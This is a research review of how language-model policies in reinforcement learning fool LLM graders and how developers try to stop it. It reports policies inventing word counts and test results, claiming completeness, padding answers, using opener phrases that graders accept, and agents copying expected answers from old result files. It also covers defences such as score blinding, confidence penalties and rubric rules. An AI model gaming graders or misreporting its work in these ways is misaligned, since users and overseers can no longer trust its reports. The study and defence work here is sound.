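The only numbers in the published refusal are the essay's length, which comes from the user's request, and the "100%" in "100% forbidden", which describes that request. Neither is a score for the answer, even though the training grader used a scale of 0 to 9 and a "9" at the end of the answer would have matched the form of the grader's output.

The verbal self-assessment probably did help. It praised the refusal for being correct, giving a clear reason and offering alternatives, and gpt-oss-120b's reasoning repeated all three points in the same order. But the reasoning also accepted the made-up usage policy, which could have been enough to earn the 9. Liu and colleagues don't report a test that removes only one part of the answer, so the self-assessment's contribution is unknown.

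The pairwise example is a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. It comes with the note "tested on macOS Python 3.10", which is close to a numeric claim because the version number makes the test sound specific. The policy had no way to run code, and any real test would have failed because the script calls a `screenshot` function that MoviePy, the video library it uses, doesn't have.

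GPT-4.1's verdict on this example rests on the formatting requirements that the policy had inserted and doesn't mention the supposed test. The rest of the self-praise is in words, with no score here either. But the published version omits repetitive parts of the output, and Liu and colleagues don't count figures across their samples, so some outputs may have contained scores.

Anyone with the outputs could easily test this by having the same grader score each answer with the self-assessment deleted, and then with it replaced by only a "9" or "3".

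### An answer that claimed 7,000 words

The closest case to a planted number that emerged without a built-in bonus comes from *OPD Before RL*, a study of how to prepare a policy for rubric-based training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a small policy on science answers from a larger model, which could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. They then trained the policy with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B as a grader that marked each criterion as met or not met, without explanation.

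One task asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, a physics formula, under a constraint on how close particles may be. After 600 steps of GRPO, the policy described an answer instead of writing one. It wrote that the derivation was complete, every section was clearly labeled, and "The answer is at least 7000 words long". Qwen3-32B gave it full marks. A policy prepared differently wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648.

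The word count was almost certainly false. In English, 7,000 words normally take more than 9,000 tokens, and the grader's context held at most 8,192 tokens, including the rubric.

This is a numeric claim in a highly rewarded answer, and nobody had added a bonus for it. But it's uncertain whether the figure raised the reward. If the rubric had a criterion about length, the claim may well have satisfied it. The answer also made several claims without figures, and the researchers didn't test the effect of removing the number.

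A search for phrases that signal such claims flagged 75.2% of this policy's answers at step 600, compared with 1.7% for the policy that was prepared differently. The search covered references to the rubric and claims about correctness, structure, length and numerical requirements, so the share of answers that contained a figure could be much lower.

Wang, Shi and colleagues had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, this time with instructions to quote supporting text and not to give credit for claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since the unflagged answers kept their original grades, the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 on average.

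Some of that loss may come from stricter grading, since a grader that has to find a quotation for each criterion could also mark down honest answers. The other policy's average hardly moved, from 0.894 to 0.889, but this is weak evidence because only 1.7% of its answers were graded again. When a separate test with GPT-4o-mini applied a similar rule to every answer, the gap between the two methods was much smaller (0.815 against 0.829 for the 7-billion-parameter policies), though these scores may come from different points in training.

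The claims probably started in the fine-tuning data. The larger model's instructions forbade mentioning the rubric, but a model trying to maximise its score could still describe its answer as complete and well organised. The policy would have learned to do this in fine-tuning, and GRPO would then have reinforced it whenever the claim raised the grader's score. The contaminated examples in *Countdown-Code* worked in much the same way.

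A second run supports this account. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise the score, the policy learned instead to write outlines that told the reader what a good answer should contain. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it recommended including "a quantitative example of 100,000 writes resulting in a 10% reduction in lifespan". It never gave the example, yet the grader awarded 30 points out of 30. The figures may have made the answer look as though it contained the example. By step 896, a rule for detecting outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, though the rule could also flag legitimate advice.

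Stating a word count and claiming that "each section is clearly labelled" both suit a grader that checks criteria one at a time, because each addresses a criterion that a rubric might include. A self-assigned "9/10" doesn't address any such criterion, so it would have to work indirectly, by making the grader more generous overall. Training with yes-or-no criteria therefore rewards a policy more directly for making specific false claims than for giving itself a score.

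The model may also have nothing left to gain from adding claims. At step 600 in the first run, all eight answers had full marks in 41.2% of groups, so no further claim could raise the grade in those groups.

### No run with self-assigned scores

Other policies raised their grades in ways unrelated to self-assessment. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a Qwen3-4B policy trained on medical rubrics learned to bury its advice in extra material. It answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters. Its score on rubrics like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The study reports that the policy raised its score mainly by giving long, unrequested advice, and doesn't mention self-assigned scores.

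Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. These results explain much of what the policy learned. Adding "9/10" to the same answers would show whether a self-assigned score raises the reward as much as an irrelevant medical detail does.

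Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work by He and colleagues, whose models wrote "verbose self-evaluations" to fool graders that used rubrics, but this is also evidence about words rather than numbers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that self-play on school maths can make a grader accept more answers without making more of them correct, but that result doesn't isolate the effect of numbers either.

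These studies don't report self-assigned scores, but that is weak evidence that policies don't learn to write them. Most of the researchers were looking for something else, and a search for praise or references to a rubric could easily miss a short "9/10". Policies may also write such scores so rarely unprompted that a run of a few hundred steps would produce few to reinforce.

Much of the data probably exists already. Anyone who has kept the answers from these runs could count scores, confidence figures and test claims at each step, and compare the counts with those from a run without the bonus or with a different grader. Researchers could also use Wang and colleagues' set-up to test whether a policy learns to use numbers or words sooner, by giving the bonus only for a self-assigned score in one run and only for praise without a figure in another.

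## Reports from working systems, and invented results

Developers have also found models fooling their graders in runs that had another purpose. The models got high marks by using tidy formatting, empty phrases, misleading calculations and words that a grader scored highly, and by praising their own answers. None of the main tricks was a self-assigned score, though some involved claims that a grader could have checked but didn't.

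### Wrong answers that looked right

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an accident in a project on teaching models to decline unanswerable questions. Su trained four models with GRPO on four mixes of rewards, for a total of 16 runs. In one run, Su trained a Qwen3-4B policy only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one. Little changed for about 400 steps. Within a few hundred more, GPT-4o went from marking about 5% of the policy's answers correct to marking 95% correct on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions the policy had never trained on. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

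A check of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training gave a lower share, 31.3%, and Su doesn't reconcile the two figures. But only 6.7% of the answers contained the correct answer or its main words. Five regradings of the same answers all gave between 32% and 34%, so the result wasn't just random variation in GPT-4o's grading. The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented sections called "Key context". GPT-4o was given the correct answer each time, so a reference answer doesn't always prevent grading errors like these.

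To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o and then GPT-5 reformat the answers without changing their content. GPT-4o graded all the versions.

| Policy | Test | Marked correct: original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on a mix of tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
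| | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the scores of the two ordinary policies by 7 to 17 points, which Su takes as proof that GPT-4o rewards structure. That may be right, but the reformatting models have far more factual knowledge stored in them than a 4-billion-parameter policy and could have corrected some answers. The larger gains with GPT-5 would fit with such corrections. Su doesn't report how many reformatted responses contained the correct answer, which would help settle the question.

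Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt, lowered the grader's temperature from 0.5 to 0, and has not seen the behaviour since. But Su doesn't report repeating the original run with the original grader, so the first run may have been a fluke. The 16 runs weren't interchangeable, but even if they had been, one case in 16 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.2% and 30%.

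*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another accident, which happened while a policy was being trained with Qwen2.5-72B as the grader, again with reference answers. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They were just opening phrases such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them, but the grader kept rewarding them.

Zhao and colleagues then tested such phrases on a range of graders. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted each of three English openers as a correct answer 67% to 71% of the time. GPT-4o did so 22% to 29% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 12% to 15%.

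The cause of the reward is clearer here than in Su's case, because an answer that contains only an opening phrase has nothing else to earn a good grade. Su's policy changed the length, layout and wording of its answers at once. A self-assigned score would usually accompany a real answer, so its effect would be harder to isolate, as in Su's case. However, the collapse occurred in a single run and involved no numbers.

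### Calculations and vocabulary

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown puzzles, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. A fixed copy of the same model graded the solutions without a reference answer, and a program separately checked whether each solution was correct.

Simonds and colleagues tried four grading prompts. With three, the policy learned to get wrong solutions accepted, and its reward rose further above its true score. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, much as it did when the program supplied the reward. The policy and grader models were the same each time, so the prompt's wording seems to have caused the difference.

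The policies fooled small graders with "deceptive formatting and misleading calculations". To guard against persuasive commentary, the grader saw only the text inside the answer tags, so the calculations must have been in the solution itself. Of these cases, this one comes closest to figures swaying a grader. But Simonds and colleagues don't give a separate rate for misleading calculations or compare the same wrong solution with and without one. A small model may also accept a wrong sum without being persuaded by it, simply because it is bad at checking arithmetic.

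They found that GPT-4o resisted these attempts. With GPT-4o as the grader, another 7-billion-parameter policy raised its score on a set of integration problems from 50% to 67%, even though GPT-4o scored only 42%. Both the task and the policy had changed, so the better outcome can't be attributed to the grader alone. GPT-4o's resistance also has limits, since Su's policy fooled it even when GPT-4o had a reference answer.

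A model can also be adapted to a grader's preferences without training its weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on systems that review contracts and code. A language model called the optimiser rewrites another model's instructions, and the system keeps the version that scores best. In one compliance test, a grader compared the reviewing model's explanations with those of human experts. The optimiser rewrote the instructions so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of the grader's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model got no better at finding faulty clauses.

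The size of that jump is uncertain. Wahi's compliance tests had at most 19 cases each. In a set that small, 23.1% can only mean 3 out of 13, and no number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0%. Unless Wahi pooled several tests, the two rates cover different numbers of cases. Wahi also doesn't report how the same explanations score without the stock passage, which would show how much of the gain came from the vocabulary.

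Still, the case matters for planted numbers because the habit spread so quickly. A policy trained with GRPO has to produce a trick by chance before training can reinforce it, but an optimiser that rewrites instructions can put a phrase into nearly every answer with a single edit. A trick's rarity beforehand therefore gives little protection. If such an optimiser found that a grader gave higher scores to answers with test counts, it could add an instruction to include one in every answer.

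Another of Wahi's cases shows why such jumps need checking. An optimiser was rewriting a model's instructions for rating code from 1 to 5, to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. It replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, and the model stopped giving usable ratings. The surrounding software silently filled in a 3 each time. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the original ratings were. Anyone who sees a grade change after the text changes should first check that the grader produced it.

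### Self-praise and a score of zero

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest report of self-praise from a working training system. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on writing and conversation, using more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs that concentrated on a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers collected answers with unusually high rewards, sorted them into recurring patterns, and wrote a rule against two of them: praise for the user's question at the start of an answer, and praise for the answer itself, as in "a well-structured and comprehensive response".

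In all later stages of training, an answer that broke the rule scored zero, however good the rest of it was. The researchers say this prevented spikes in reward and let them train for longer.

They describe the rule as a deterministic filter, but the published version is a set of step-by-step instructions for a language model, which can make mistakes. The model looks for a positive remark about the answer, a note commending its completeness, structure or sources, or a similar remark in bold type. It is unclear whether a closing "Overall: 9/10" would count, since it contains no word of praise. "I tested this on 200 lists" would almost certainly pass the filter, since it describes work rather than evaluating the answer.

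Huang, Zhuang and colleagues don't report how often self-praise appeared, or compare two runs that differ only in the rule. Their method of finding self-praise also can't show that it raised the grade, because the grader could have ignored it in the high-scoring answers. To find out, they would need to know how common self-praise was in answers with ordinary rewards and, better still, to regrade the same answers without it.

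### What accidents leave out

Reports like these are more likely to cover dramatic failures. Su noticed a sudden change in a graph, Zhao and colleagues saw answers shrink to a few words, and Huang, Zhuang and colleagues searched the answers with the highest rewards. A "9/10" that added a tenth of a point to the score of an otherwise normal answer would cause no sudden change, and GRPO could still reinforce it. So the lack of reports of people finding self-assigned scores by accident is weak evidence that models don't write them.

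Developers of the largest models also check their own models for cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" in its alignment assessment. Specification gaming means following the literal wording of a task without fulfilling its purpose. This category is much wider than text written to sway a grader, so a rate for it wouldn't show how often a model adds numbers for that purpose.

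Cheating may be getting rarer in the newest models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but a model could cheat less without making fewer unsupported claims about its work.

### Invented results

Numeric claims need separate treatment because a false one can raise a grade even if the model didn't write it to influence the grader. A model summarizing its work on a coding task may falsely write "all 200 tests passed" because such summaries tend to include lines like that. This still misleads the user, and if the grader gives credit for the claim, training will reinforce it.

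These reports measure false claims in general but don't count invented figures. In Su's odd run, 55% of the HotpotQA answers contained an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run. About 74% of the answers that GPT-4o marked correct didn't contain the correct answer. We can't calculate from these two rates how often GPT-4o accepted invented context, because some answers with such sections may have been right and others may have fooled GPT-4o in another way. Wang, Shi and colleagues searched their policy's answers for phrases, but they didn't separate out figures either.

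Measuring the effect directly would require knowing how often the claim is false and how much the grade falls when a false claim is deleted and nothing else changes. A simple way to measure the first is to set tasks where the model can't run code, so any test result it reports must be invented. One example is the "tested on macOS" note that Liu and colleagues' policy attached to a broken script. Models might invent fewer results when they can run real tests, so the rate would also have to be measured in ordinary conditions.

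AI-written research papers pose the same problem on a larger scale. A table of accuracies can be plausible and consistent with the text around it even if nobody ran the experiment. A grader that reads only the paper can catch an impossible figure or a total that doesn't add up, but detecting plausible invented results requires the saved outputs or a way to rerun the code. None of the reports here measures how often such papers contain invented results or how often graders accept them.

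### Reading a claim and checking it

Some numeric claims can be checked from the answer alone. To check a stated length of 7,000 words, a program can count the words in the answer, and the program that Simonds and colleagues used could check whether a Countdown solution reached its target. A claim about something that happened outside the answer can't be checked this way, because a true report and a false one can be identical word for word.

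Suppose a policy tests half of its answers and always mentions the tests. If it also claims tests for 10% of the untested answers, about 91% of its claims are true, and a grader would be right to give them weight. If training then teaches it to claim tests every time, only half of the claims are true, and they no longer help the grader identify which answers were tested. The grader could not detect this change by reading the answers carefully. With a log of the commands the policy ran, the grader could separate true claims from false ones equally well before and after this training.

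More careful reading does help graders with emptier claims. When Wang, Shi and colleagues regraded their policy's answers, telling the grader to quote supporting text and ignore bare claims lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422. A further check removed credit where the quoted text was missing, was only a heading, or just called for an answer, but this lowered the average only to 0.404. In the run where the policy wrote outlines instead of answers, regrading lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362.

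But a quotation proves only that the words are in the answer. "I tested this on 200 random lists" can be quoted exactly and still be false. The researchers' stricter prompt for GPT-4o-mini also tells it not to penalise ordinary mistakes or hallucinations, because the prompt was meant to find answers that claimed to contain something they didn't. GPT-4o-mini could therefore treat an invented accuracy figure as a hallucination and not penalise it.

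In Wahi's contract reviews, agents with access to the file system scored 100% on a test of 47 cases by copying the expected answers from old result files they had found. The same system scored 68.1% in a sealed environment without tools. The recorded steps showed the agents opening the files, but a grader that read only the final answers would have had no basis for marking them wrong, because they matched the answer key.

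However, nobody had found this by reading the logs at random. One of the 47 cases was faulty and required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest review would do that, so a perfect score was a sign that something had gone wrong. Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose and investigates any perfect score.

A log is only useful if the model being graded can't write to it, so the surrounding system has to record the commands and their output. Even then, a number can match the log without supporting the conclusion. If the model that proposed taking the middle value of a sorted list had really tested it on 200 lists, all of odd length, the log would show 200 passes even though the method fails on lists of even length.

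## Hiding the number, or making inflation costly

A log can show whether a model ran 200 tests, but not whether its answer deserves a 9/10 or whether the model should be 95% sure of it. Developers have two main options for such ratings and confidence figures. They can delete the figure before the grader reads the answer, so the model gains nothing by inflating it, or they can keep it and reduce the reward when it turns out to be wrong.

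### Score blinding

Score blinding removes scores and confidence figures from an answer before the grader sees it. In the answer about medians, for example, this means separating the advice from the remarks about it, then deleting the "9/10" and the "95%". The grader scores what remains, and the user can still get the full text.

The claim about testing 200 lists is neither a score nor a confidence figure, so it remains in the answer and could still raise the grade. A developer could delete such claims too, but that would remove honest test reports along with invented ones.

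Separating the confidence figure from the answer is easiest when the prompt requires a fixed format, such as a last line that contains only that figure. Without one, the developer has to find the figure with a text search, which will miss phrases like "nine out of ten", or have a language model edit it out, which may change the answer. Even with a fixed format, a policy can move its persuasion into the part that the grader reads. In Simonds and colleagues' puzzle runs, the grader saw only the text inside the answer tags, but misleading calculations still got through.

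Still, deleting such figures has a big advantage over warning the grader to ignore them, because it doesn't depend on the grader following an instruction. If two answers differ only in a deleted figure, the grader receives the same text twice, so any difference in the grade is noise.

The figures can still change during training because GRPO also reinforces the deleted words in a good answer. Leaving those words out of the training update would prevent this. But a blinded grader can't reward the policy for stating its confidence accurately, so a model that already writes 10/10 almost every time would probably continue to.

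### Betting on the answer

Leng and colleagues combined blinding with a penalty for misplaced confidence, in a method they call PPO-C. Whenever a prompt asks for a confidence figure, a program cuts the figure out of the answer and the reward model scores the rest. The program then adjusts this blind reward, r̂, using the figure it removed:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δr)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. Δr is a running average of blind rewards, which moves a tenth of the way towards the latest batch's average at each step. If the policy states no confidence, s counts as 0.5 and the reward stays at r̂.

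Leng and colleagues set w to 2. Suppose the running average is 1.5 and a below-average answer has a blind reward of 1.0. With a stated confidence of 0.9, its reward is 1.0 + 2 × (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. With a confidence of 0.1, it is 1.4. For a better answer, with a blind reward of 2.0, the reward is 2.4 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.6 at 0.1.

When w is 2, the formula simplifies to r = Δr + 2s(r̂ − Δr), so the stated confidence, s, works like a stake in a bet. A policy that states 0 gets the running average regardless of its answer's quality, while one that states 1 doubles its answer's distance from that average.

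The formula's weakness is that it is linear in s, so it favours extreme figures. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of scoring 0.5 above the running average and a 40% chance of scoring 0.5 below it. Stating 100% instead of 60% raises its expected reward by 0.08. The best figure to state is 100% whenever the policy's expected score is even slightly above the average, and 0% whenever it is below.

The formula also compares the answer's reward with the average reward instead of checking whether the answer is correct. Some questions may get low rewards even for correct answers, and PPO-C would then train the policy to state low confidence in those answers.

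### Retraining the grader

Leng and colleagues' other method, PPO-M, leaves the figure in place and tries to repair the reward model. They took pairs of answers with a clear difference in quality and made two copies of each answer, one with a random high figure and one with a random low figure. They then fine-tuned the reward model to favour the high figure on the better answer and the low figure on the worse one, by minimising

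loss = −log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

R is the reward for an answer with its figure, and σ maps any difference to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as each difference grows in the intended direction.

Each gap is between two copies of the same answer, so this training doesn't teach the reward model which of two different answers is better. Leng and colleagues therefore started from a reward model already trained to judge this. After the fine-tuning, Llama's reward model gave the worse answers higher scores with low figures than with high ones, and its choices between answers without figures hardly changed.

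The table compares both methods with the run in which the policy was asked for its confidence but the grader was left unrepaired. Each figure is an average over the six question sets, with the policy answering directly.

| Policy | Measure | PPO with requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| | Accuracy | 53.8% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Calibration error | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
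| | Accuracy | 55.4% | 55.7% | 55.1% |

Both methods lowered calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, also changed little. Llama scored 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C, compared with 8.00 with ordinary PPO.

However, an overconfident model can lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence in every answer, and much of the improvement seems to come from this. A better test of whether the confidence figures are useful is how often a right answer gets a higher figure than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. For Llama, this rate rose from 51% to 56% with PPO-M and 54% with PPO-C. For Mistral, it fell from 54% to 52% with PPO-M and barely changed with PPO-C. Llama also remained very overconfident on school maths. After PPO-C, it got 10% of those problems right when answering directly, but its calibration error of 0.80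 implies an average confidence of about 90%.

The same idea worked better without a separate reward model. Leng and colleagues added the PPO-M loss to a method that trains the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, and used it on a version of Mistral that had already been trained this way. The calibration error fell from 0.40 to 0.26, and right answers got higher figures than wrong ones 61% of the time, up from 55%. Further training on the same pairs without figures gave an error of 0.32 and a rate of 54%. So the extra data explains about half of the drop in error, but not the better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

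PPO-C's main comparison lacks an equivalent control, which would be a policy trained with the number removed and no adjustment. Without one, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came just from removing the number.

### Making honesty the best policy

A proper scoring rule avoids PPO-C's pull towards extremes. Under such a rule, a policy gets the best expected result by stating its true chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For a policy with a 60% chance of being right, the expected loss is

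stating 0.60: 0.6 × 0.40² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.24

stating 0.95: 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625

In general, if p is the true chance and c is the stated one, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty itself and doesn't depend on c, while the second is the loss added by misstating that uncertainty.

Because that second term is a square, small exaggerations are barely penalised. Overstating by 35 points adds 0.1225 to the expected loss, but overstating by 5 points adds only 0.0025. Some inflation can therefore still raise the reward if the grader slightly prefers high figures. Suppose the reward is the grade minus the Brier loss. If the grade rises by 0.1 as stated confidence goes from 0 to 1, the best figure is 5 points above the honest one. If the grade rises by 0.8, a policy with a 60% chance of being right does best by claiming certainty. Hiding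 the number from the grader removes this incentive, so combining the two defences works better than using the Brier penalty alone.

### Confidence rewards that backfire

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating its true confidence in an answer, but not for choosing a better answer. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared rewards of this kind on questions with known answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets. This is because a policy that answers wrongly on purpose and states 0% confidence has a loss of 0, whereas an honest policy with a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.24.

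The remedy is to add a point for a correct answer. If the reward is this point minus the Brier loss, an honest policy can expect

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, the chance of being right, so improving the answer always increases it. But if the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. With a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. A logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%, has the same flaw when the chance of being right is below about 65%.

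They found the effect in practice on a set of questions about short source texts, after removing two of the texts at random. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier loss | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
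| Brier loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the policy lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from the arithmetic. Some of its answers were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double penalty cut accuracy to nearly zero on one set of maths problems but did no visible harm on another, so a developer who tested it only on the second set would have thought it was safe.

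Rewarding correctness alone left the most overconfidence. The single Brier penalty produced a well-calibrated model on the maths set whose results Tan and colleagues plotted in detail, and it also left less overconfidence than the correctness reward did in most of the other runs. They left out standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, and the guarantee of honesty may not hold when that step is included.

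Scoring stated confidence against correctness requires knowing which answers are right. In open-ended work, the grader's verdict has to stand in for correctness, so the policy learns to predict the grader's approval instead of the truth. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. A policy with a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%. If the grader can also see the figure, a high one may make it more likely to accept the answer, which rewards the policy for inflating the figure further. The grader should therefore judge the answer with the figure hidden, and a program should then compare the verdict with the stated confidence.

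### Paying for an accurate self-assigned score

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a large training system that does roughly this with self-assigned scores. The model writes mathematical proofs, and a trained verifier grades each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers had noticed that when the model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws.

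They therefore made the model end each response with a written self-evaluation and a score on the same scale, and rewarded it for getting the score right:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-assigned score − proof score|) × quality of the self-evaluation

If the response breaks the required format, the reward is zero. The quality term comes from a second check of whether the flaws listed in the self-evaluation exist and justify the score. Without this check, a model could get the full bonus by matching the verifier's score and inventing the reasons.

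The verifier's published prompt has placeholders for the problem and the proof, but not for the self-evaluation. The self-assigned score therefore can't sway the proof's grade, and it affects the reward only through its accuracy.

A worthless proof earns nothing if the model gives it a 1, and up to 0.24 if the model gives it a 0. A perfect proof earns up to 1.0 with a self-assigned 1, and 0.76 with a 0. The weights also avoid the problem that Tan and colleagues describe. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of writing a perfect proof and an 80% chance of writing a worthless one. If it does its best, gives itself a 0 and explains that score well, its expected reward is 0.344. A deliberately worthless proof with the same self-assigned score would earn 0.24.

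This isn't a proper scoring rule for probabilities, because the penalty is the plain distance between the scores, not the squared distance. A model with a 60% chance of a perfect proof and a 40% chance of a worthless one does best by giving itself a 1. The penalty is reasonable for predicting one of three grades, but it wouldn't teach a model to write "60% sure".

The trained model's self-assigned scores helped identify its better attempts. Shao and colleagues ran 32 separate attempts at each problem shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to seven rounds of revision per attempt. The attempt with the highest self-assigned score was significantly better than the average attempt at the same problem.

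The verifier that graded these attempts shares much of its training with the model that wrote them, so the two may overlook the same errors. Human experts confirmed the strongest proofs, including solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, but they didn't check the self-assigned scores across all the attempts. Shao and colleagues also don't report a run without the self-grading bonus, so we don't know how much the bonus contributed.

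### Rules against answers that justify themselves

Another way to discourage inflation is to tell the grader to mark it down. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did this when it trained its model Kimi K2 on open-ended tasks. A version of the model compared pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics, one of which prohibits any sentence or clause "that explains why the response is good" or how it met the user's request. A sentence that only describes the answer's content doesn't break the rule.

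"This response covers every point you asked for" clearly breaks the rule. A bare "9/10" is a less certain case, since it rates the answer without explaining anything. The grader can also weigh most of the rubrics against its own judgment, so a violation doesn't automatically fail an answer, unlike under the rule from *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, which set the score to zero.

Moonshot reports no comparison of training with and without the rule. It does acknowledge that the grader may favour answers that sound confident even where doubt is appropriate, because its rules also discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". An honest "60% sure" could then lower an answer's grade as much as an inflated self-rating of "9/10". A grader that penalises expressions of doubt would add to the overconfidence that Leng and colleagues found, which is a good reason to hide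 confidence figures from the grader instead of penalising them.

The closest thing to a test of such a rule is in He and colleagues' *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of training models to follow complex instructions. In early runs, the model being trained, a Llama 4 Maverick, added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and misled the grader into giving high rewards. The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One required the response to be free of oddities "such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other required it to be complete and not cut off. An answer that failed any criterion, including these two, earned no reward.

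When the researchers removed the two criteria, the policy went back to misleading remarks and overlong responses. With them in, it wrote more coherent and relevant answers. Moonshot's rule lacks this kind of comparison between training runs, but the researchers judged theirs by reading outputs and give no rates. They also removed both criteria at once, so we can't tell whether the one about self-evaluation caused the effect. They had separately fine-tuned the grader on human judgments, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 (1 is perfect), and they found that this also made it harder to fool.

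None of this shows what would happen with numbers. A policy could end its answer with "9/10" and still meet the criterion, because so short an addition wouldn't make the answer "very verbose".

A rule can also limit what earns credit instead of restricting the wording. Wang, Shi and colleagues told their grader to give no credit for bare claims of correctness, but they used this instruction only to regrade finished answers. A model trained under it from the start might stop making such claims, or it might learn to make claims that look like evidence.

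Another approach may be to avoid teaching models to make such claims. The researchers' other policy, which rarely made them, wrote its own answers instead of copying a larger model's complete answers, and the larger model supplied its probabilities for the next word at each point. They suggest that this method passes on fewer of the larger model's claims, but it also changed other things about the policy, such as how varied its outputs were.

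### Praise without a number, and numbers that belong

A policy can reword whatever a filter or rule forbids, so "9/10" can become "near-perfect" and "95% sure" can become "there is no real doubt". Wang and colleagues describe a grader's biases, including those towards long answers and self-certification, as deeply entangled, so removing one leaves the others for a policy to exploit. For example, when Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern their policy had exploited, it soon found a substitute. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work noting that fixed rubrics become outdated as policies change. A developer who adds a rule against self-assigned scores would need to keep reading high-scoring answers to see what replaces those scores.

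Removing numbers from an answer can also delete content the grader is meant to assess. One rubric in *AdvancedIF* asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, sorted by duration, with each time in hours and minutes. A grader that couldn't see the times would have to guess whether the hikes were in the right order and the times in the right format. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, requires criteria to refer to specific data from the task, such as dollar amounts. Its guidelines also warn against "performative quantification", which presumably means adding figures for show. Distinguishing those figures from necessary ones requires reading the task, so a filter that only searches for digits can't do it.

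Even "9/10" can belong in an answer. It may be the verdict in a film review, or the mark a user wants when asking for feedback on an essay. "70%" can be the whole answer to a question about the chance of rain. A filter has to work out what each number refers to, and if it removed one that belonged, a good answer would look incomplete.

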